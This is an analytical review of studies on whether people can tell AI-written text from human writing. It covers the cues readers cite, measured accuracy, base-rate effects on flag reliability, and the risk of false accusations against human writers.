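People often explain their judgements by naming faults that don't distinguish human from machine writing. For *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues showed 42 students in New Zealand twenty short answers to survey questions. People had written half of the answers. ChatGPT had written the other half, which a program designed to hide machine authorship had then reworded. Twenty-two students said they took spelling or grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author. But a grammar checker found 10 mistakes in the human answers and 13 in the reworded ones. ChatGPT's original versions had none, so mistakes were a useful cue only before the rewording.

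The students also took length and unnecessary justification as signs of a machine. The machine answers were somewhat longer on average (71 words compared with 58), but with so few texts the difference could be chance. Lebrun and colleagues suspect that the students relied too much on length, because the longer a human answer was, the more often the students mistook it for a machine's.

Word choice can be just as unhelpful. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who tried to pick out a machine translation cited word choice in 8 of 17 right guesses and 9 of 13 wrong ones. Popular beliefs, such as that em dashes are a sign of AI or that AI avoids swearing, came up 5 times in each group. Awkwardly literal wording was somewhat more common in the right guesses, but the numbers are very small.

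By 2026, people were citing contradictory signs of machine writing. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 74 surveys from at least 44 high-school and university students in Vermont. Over 90% of respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some said AI writing "often has foolish and simple mistakes", while others said it has no mistakes in spelling or grammar. Some described its vocabulary as fancy and others as plain. One student described it as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors.

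In any one setting, mistakes and their absence can't both be signs of machine writing, because if one raises the odds that a machine wrote the text, the other must lower them. Suppose that 60% of people's texts and 30% of a model's contain a mistake. Finding a mistake then halves the odds that the model wrote the text, and finding none multiplies them by $0.7/0.4=1.75$.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the students didn't always mean the same type of mistake. A chatbot can spell perfectly and still get its facts wrong. Also, if most people make one or two slips per page, a flawless page and a garbled one might each point to a machine. But neither possibility explains why some students disagreed about grammar in general.

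### What fits the context

Morgenstern and colleagues compared the students with Wikipedia editors, who label pages they believe contain AI-generated text. Students most consistently described AI writing as neutral, unemotional and unwilling to give an opinion, while editors complained that it was too enthusiastic, promotional or insistent on the importance of its subject.

Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. For example, people expect feelings and opinions from a friend but neutrality from an encyclopedia. The complaints support this, since people often called a text "too" detailed or "overly" friendly rather than objecting to detail or friendliness itself.

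Judging by context is partly sensible. How strongly a trait suggests a machine depends on how often people write that way in that setting, so neutrality could be a sign of a machine in a message from a friend but not in an encyclopedia. But people also misjudge settings. Someone who writes a Wikipedia article about their own employer may sound promotional, and someone writing in a second language may be more formal than a friend expects. A mismatch shows that the writer, human or machine, didn't follow the usual conventions.

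### What Wikipedia editors name

The Wikipedia data contain 11,882 flags from October 2024 to September 2026, of which 6,046 came with a reason. Morgenstern and colleagues gave each reason one or more labels. The table shows how often editors named the faults this report covers. Exact counts are public only for the 25 most common labels, the least common of which was used 83 times.

| Fault | Examples of labels | Number of reasons |
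|---|---|---|
| Overused phrases | Vocabulary typical of language models | 1,469 (24%) |
| Invented sources | "Hallucinated citations", "fake citations" | At most 83 per label |
| Factual and grammatical errors | "Incorrect facts", "grammatical errors" | At most 83 per label |
| Repetition | "Repeated words" | At most 83 per label |
| Length | "Verbose prose", "wordy" | At most 83 per label |
| Self-contradiction | "Inconsistencies" | At most 83 per label |

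Each label in the lower rows appeared in no more than 1.4% of reasons. Editors named vocabulary far more often than any of the other faults, though they also often named other matters of style. They cited superficial analysis in 16% of reasons and a promotional tone in 13%. Some of what they called superficial analysis may have been padding.

The low figures for invented sources may understate how often editors cite them as a reason, because the complaint is split across at least ten labels. If each label had close to 83 uses, together they would account for almost 14% of reasons. Two-fifths of all reasons also cite Wikipedia's own list of signs, which includes invented references. Still, the contrast with vocabulary is what we would expect if editors mostly name what they can see without opening a source.

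Three of the 797 editors placed about 70% of the flags, so these counts reflect the habits of a few very active people as much as those of a community. The study also did not check whether the flags were correct.

The reasons have also become less informative. In January and February 2026, between 63% and 78% of flags had a reason of at least four words. By August and September, the share was 20% to 26%, and many editors gave only a link. The share of reasons that named any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026. Most of the links led to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Other editors can see from such a link that someone has already discussed the page, but usually not which fault made it look like AI text.

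### Signs that people rarely produce

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, the list that editors cite, is more cautious than many of its users. It describes conventions typical of chatbots, but notes that some human text has them too and that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia.

A few signs are much stronger evidence of machine writing than any feature of style. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* mentions placeholder codes that ChatGPT leaves behind when it tries to add a link, and phrases such as "I hope this helps" in the middle of an article. Almost nobody would type such a code, so its presence shows that someone pasted text from a chatbot, though not how much of the rest came from there.

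The guide also lists false publication numbers and broken links. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the other twelve, so a number made up at random fails the check nine times out of ten. But a person who mistypes one digit of a real ISBN also produces a number that fails. Broken links are even weaker evidence, because real pages often disappear. A link is more suspicious if the Internet Archive has no copy of the page either.

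Publishing such a list helps people remove the signs as well as find them. Morgenstern and colleagues describe *Humanizer*, a set of instructions that AI agents can use to strip the guide's patterns from a text. By November 2026, it had over 63,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Morgenstern and colleagues also became very conscious of every em dash and every list of three while writing their own paper. If many writers react like this, both parts of the fraction will keep changing, and last year's estimate will be unreliable.

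### Book reviews that suspect AI

Reviews show what readers say when nobody has asked them about AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored the reviews and flagged 38 (4.4%) for suspecting that AI had written the book, but two of those did not mention AI authorship. The remaining 36 gave the following as their main evidence.

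| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| None | 7 |
| Poor writing, such as bad grammar | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated pictures | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

As on Wikipedia, reviewers cited style far more often than false statements. One reviewer cited two alleged habits of phrasing, em dashes and sentences with three points, and also complained that the book kept returning to the same topic. Reviewers also took bad grammar as a sign of AI. Dibia contrasts this with a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and others, in which frequent users of chatbots took perfect grammar as the sign.

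Two reviewers suspected AI use in books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT came out. The prior odds of AI use in those books are practically zero, so even very repetitive prose can't make the suspicion plausible. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general criticism of formulaic writing.

The subject of a book also affects how readers explain its faults. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13% of those for books in the AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books on history, self-help and gardening. Books about AI may put the idea in readers' minds. Greater suspicion could also be reasonable if more of those books are machine-written. Suspicion was higher for self-published books, which fits that explanation, but nobody knows which of the books AI wrote.

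An accusation of machine writing may be a way to dismiss what someone said rather than a judgement about authorship. In the Vermont survey, students read an exchange in which one person gives a balanced answer about cutting off contact with someone, and the other replies that it "feels very chatgpt". When asked why the second person said this, some students pointed to the dashes or the lack of a clear opinion. Others thought the person wanted to dismiss the answer and end the argument.

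## How accurately do readers recognise machine writing by these signs?

To test how well people recognise machine writing, researchers give them texts of known origin and measure both the share of machine-written texts they catch and the share of human-written texts they wrongly flag. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader who flags everything catches all the machine writing but also flags all the human writing. A reader who decides by coin toss averages 50% on both.

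### Early studies

In the first studies, untrained people did little better than chance. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and others asked people to tell human writing from text by GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) reports that people were right at most 62% of the time with GPT-2 and did no better than chance with GPT-3. Clark's team then tried training people with written guidelines, annotated examples, or comparisons of human and machine text. Training raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025).

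Maurice Jakesch and others reported similar results in 2023 for self-introductions. Dibia gives an accuracy of 50% to 52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants. The participants used poor rules to decide. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes, for example, that they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. But a model asked for a dating profile will write "I" as readily as a person would.

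In a poetry study that Dibia also cites, readers correctly told AI poems from human ones only 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. If they expected AI poems to be worse, this preference would have led them to guess wrong.

### Finding where the machine takes over

Dugan and colleagues turned the task into a game. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the opening, and in most passages a language model took over at some point. Players earned five points for stopping at the model's first sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

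In about 21,600 rounds, players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They averaged 2.08 points, and random play would have earned 1.31. When a passage contained machine text, players stopped at a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because random choices would do so about half the time and a player who always waited for the last sentence would never fail. (Some students discovered this trick, and Dugan and colleagues removed the suspicious rounds.)

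Players also gave a reason each time they stopped. The three most common reasons were a lapse of common sense, irrelevance and a contradiction of an earlier sentence. These were also the most reliable, averaging 2.5 to 2.6 points, while bad grammar was the least reliable, at 1.78. Recipes were the easiest genre, probably because they begin with a list of ingredients, so a player can spot a contradiction when a later step adds cream that isn't on the list.

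Self-contradiction was therefore a useful cue with these models, most of them versions of GPT-2. The game was a poor test of repetition as a cue, because Dugan and colleagues generated the text with a repetition penalty.

One group of players received a detailed guide to machine errors and earned course credit according to their score. Their scores rose with practice (the correlation between score and rounds played was 0.42). The other group received only basic instructions and a fixed reward, and its scores did not improve (a correlation of −0.06). The experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward, but in the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score. All the players were students on a university AI course, so other people might learn more slowly.

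### Readers who write with chatbots

The strongest evidence that some people can recognise machine writing comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a model wrote another of similar length from the same title and subtitle. Paid readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, explained each decision and received no feedback.

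Five people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. Four of them never used language models or didn't use them for writing, and they performed at about chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well on the same articles.

| First batch | Four readers who didn't write with language models | Five frequent users |
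|---|---|---|
| Machine articles caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

(The frequent users' individual scores give 3.3% for wrong flags instead of 4.0%, a difference of one judgement in 150.)

The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the frequent users, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true, and wrongly flagged many articles because the tone was neutral.

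Only the five frequent users judged the remaining batches, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. By majority vote, they missed one of the 150 machine articles and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. They still caught most of the texts the researchers had tried to disguise.

Individually, the readers were less reliable. Across all batches, one caught only 59% of the machine articles, while the other four caught 88% to 97%. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught only 5 of the 30 undisguised articles by o1-pro. Another reader had relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often and had never used Claude. On the Claude batch, this reader caught 24 of the 30 machine articles but wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human ones. Knowing one model's habits may therefore not be enough to recognise another model's writing reliably.

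Voting helps because readers make different mistakes. On average, the five experienced readers caught about 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. If their errors were independent, a majority of five such readers would catch 98% and wrongly flag 0.2%, which is close to the observed result. Voting would help the inexperienced readers little, since a majority of them would catch 62% and wrongly flag 53%.

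Nine readers are too few to show how common this skill is among people who use chatbots, or that using chatbots develops it. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to take editing work.

### The clues they used

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the frequent users' explanations into categories. The table lists the most common categories. The percentages cover right and wrong decisions, including decisions that a person had written the article.

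| Clue | Share of explanations | Typical complaint about machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words and phrases that models overuse |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Predictable patterns, such as constant lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Too perfect |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, with no surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Formal, and too similar to the rest of the article |
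| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining and irrelevant details |

Of these faults, overused phrases helped readers most in recognising machine writing. They also cited verbosity, mostly when commenting on clarity. Vocabulary sometimes misled them, and came up in 31% of the explanations for wrongly flagged human articles, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

The readers also overlooked some strong cues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five readers noticed that models favour certain names.

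Hallucination hardly helped readers recognise machine writing. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy because it didn't appear to be a significant cue for their readers, who were judging articles on many different subjects. Quotations in the articles are a partial exception. The models had only a title, a subtitle and a few instructions, so they presumably made up most of what the experts they quoted said. Readers became suspicious because all the experts sounded alike, which they could notice without checking whether the quotations were real.

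### What a flag is worth

How likely a reader's flag is to be correct also depends on the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are by a machine. A frequent user who scored as in the first batch would flag about 93 of these and 36 of the 900 human texts, so 72% of the flags would be correct. An inexperienced reader would flag 57 machine texts and 465 human ones, and only 11% of those flags would be correct, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging texts at random.

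| Share of texts that are machine-written | Chance that a frequent user's flag is right | Chance that an inexperienced reader's flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 72% | 11% |
| 50% | 96% | 52% |

The experiment corresponds to the last row because half of its articles were machine-written. Where machine writing is rare, most of the texts that the same skilled reader labelled as machine-written would be human-written.

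A majority vote of five readers is safer, but 150 human articles are too few to establish that it never makes a false accusation. A panel that wrongly flagged 2% of human articles would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 150 of them. At that rate, if 10% of texts were machine-written, about 15% of the panel's flags would be wrong.

### Tests with newer models

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-4o, and no study here has repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with the models of late 2026. The closest is *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), in which one student read 60 published introductions to linguistics papers and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same papers. The student classified 108 of the 120 correctly, identifying 54 of the machine texts and mistaking 6 of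 the human ones for machine writing.

The student relied on the structure of the argument in 118 of the 120 decisions and on writing style in 15. Introductions usually establish a topic, point out a gap in earlier research and present the new study. The models nearly always did all three, while 28% of the human introductions left at least one out. About a third of the human authors opened with earlier research, which the models did in at most 12% of their introductions. Like an overused phrase, the pattern shows only across many texts and is not a fault in any one of them.

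The result probably overstates what an ordinary reader could do. Before the test, the student received a summary of how the human and machine introductions differed, based on the same collection of papers. Half of the machine texts came from a prompt that described the standard structure, which made them more uniform. The student identified all 30 of those, but only 24 of the 30 written from a basic prompt. If 10% of introductions were machine-written, a reader with 90% accuracy would be right about only half of the ones they flagged.

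Readers of fiction did much worse in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*. Fifteen keen readers compared excerpts of about 8,000 words from published translations of novels with versions by AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. After reading one version, they correctly judged whether it was human or machine in 34 of 60 cases. After reading both, they identified the machine translation in 17 of 30. Both results are 57%, which could easily be chance.

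Specific problems in the text were better guides than general impressions. Formatting problems, such as confusing paragraph breaks, best separated right guesses from wrong ones. Readers mentioned poor sentence flow or grammar in 7 of the 17 right guesses and 4 of the 13 wrong ones. A flat voice or lack of emotion was misleading, with 2 mentions in right guesses and 5 in wrong ones. Word choice didn't help.

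Most readers seem to have assumed that the better translation was the human one. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they guessed that the translation they preferred was human, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine's. This assumption is reliable only as long as people write better than machines. Readers were also wrong in 8 of the 20 guesses about which they felt "very" or "extremely" confident.

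The two studies differ in so many ways that they can't show which difference matters most. A translator, human or machine, takes the plot, names and facts from the original text, so a model has less room to invent things or to use the names it usually picks. The linguistics student also had a detailed briefing, while the readers of fiction had to rely on what they already believed about AI.

### News, theses and short stories

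In most other recent studies, ordinary readers also performed near chance, though many of these studies used older models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human from machine writing, even when the models had only seven billion parameters. Accuracy reportedly fell after about 30 texts in a row, but the average participant judged only about two, so few people can have contributed to that finding.

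In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which included texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, people recognised 58.6% of fake AI-written news as machine-written, but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written news. Readers may partly be treating apparent falsehood as a sign of machine writing. If so, a model that makes fewer factual errors will be harder to recognise, and readers will be more likely to mistake a human-written story for machine writing if it is false.

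Experts in a subject can still struggle to recognise machine writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognising AI text, describes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts that resembled German academic writing and 64% of human ones, so they wrongly flagged 36% of the human texts. At those rates, if 10% of the theses they mark were machine-written, only about 15% of their flags would be right.

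People were not very good at telling human-written short stories from AI-written ones in a study co-authored by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Each of the 1,682 participants read one of six stories, three of them by ChatGPT, according to MITSMR Middle East. With this many readers, the result is precise for those six stories, but three machine-written stories can't represent AI fiction in general. In an experiment in the preprint, *Bot or not*, readers rated the AI story higher than the human one, but gave any story a higher rating if they believed a person had written it.

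Another difficulty with texts in real use is that researchers may not know who wrote them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the answers to an online survey. They accepted 11 participants whom the study's automatic checks had flagged, and suspected 6 whom the checks had passed. Without a confession or a record of how the answers were written, nobody can be sure whether the raters or the checks were right in every case.

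Text from 2026 models still differs measurably from human writing. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models classify 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts. Text from newer models was generally harder to recognise, but the most accurate classifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% accuracy. The human texts came from a public collection, so some may have been in Gemini's training data. If the result holds for unseen texts, readers who score near chance are missing real differences, though people might not be able to learn to spot all of them.

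### False accusations

A wrong guess in an experiment does not harm the writer, but Marketplace reports that authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after people accused them of using AI. Students face a similar risk with each essay they submit. If a teacher wrongly flags 4% of honest essays, as the frequent users did with articles, a student who submits ten essays has a 34% chance of at least one false flag. This assumes that every essay carries the same independent risk. In practice, a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's might be flagged repeatedly, while most others might never be.

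The best-known evidence of such unequal treatment is a 2023 test of detection software, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The programs wrongly classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The non-native essays that every program misclassified used especially predictable wording. False flags became much rarer when the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the non-native essays sound more native, and more common when it simplified the American pupils' vocabulary.

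Later tests show that error rates vary widely between detection programs. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editors had corrected them. The share of human texts that a detector wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. After the corrections, some detectors rated the text as more like AI writing and others rated it as less so.

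It is less clear whether human readers are equally unfair to non-native writers. Russell and colleagues used only professionally edited articles in American English, so their 4% may not apply to a student writing in a second language, for whom the figure could be higher or lower. A reader who takes perfect grammar as a sign of AI would tend to trust an essay with a learner's mistakes but suspect the same essay once an editor had corrected it. A reader who objects to a neutral tone or formal words could suspect both versions. Autistic writers may face a similar problem, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the evidence so far as anecdotal.

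Skilled readers can explain why they suspect a machine wrote a text, which gives an accused writer something to answer. Russell and colleagues consider this an advantage over software that returns only a score. But a specific explanation can still be wrong, as when a reader cites the word "crucial" as a sign of machine writing in an article that a person wrote.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions decide how many false accusations they will tolerate and choose a detector that stays below that limit. Their strictest example allows at most 0.5% of human texts to be flagged as AI, and only one of the four programs they tested met this limit while still detecting AI text accurately. The frequent users wrongly flagged 4% of the human texts in the first batch, eight times the limit. A panel of readers might meet the limit, but to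 show this with 95% confidence they would have to judge about 600 human texts without a single false flag.
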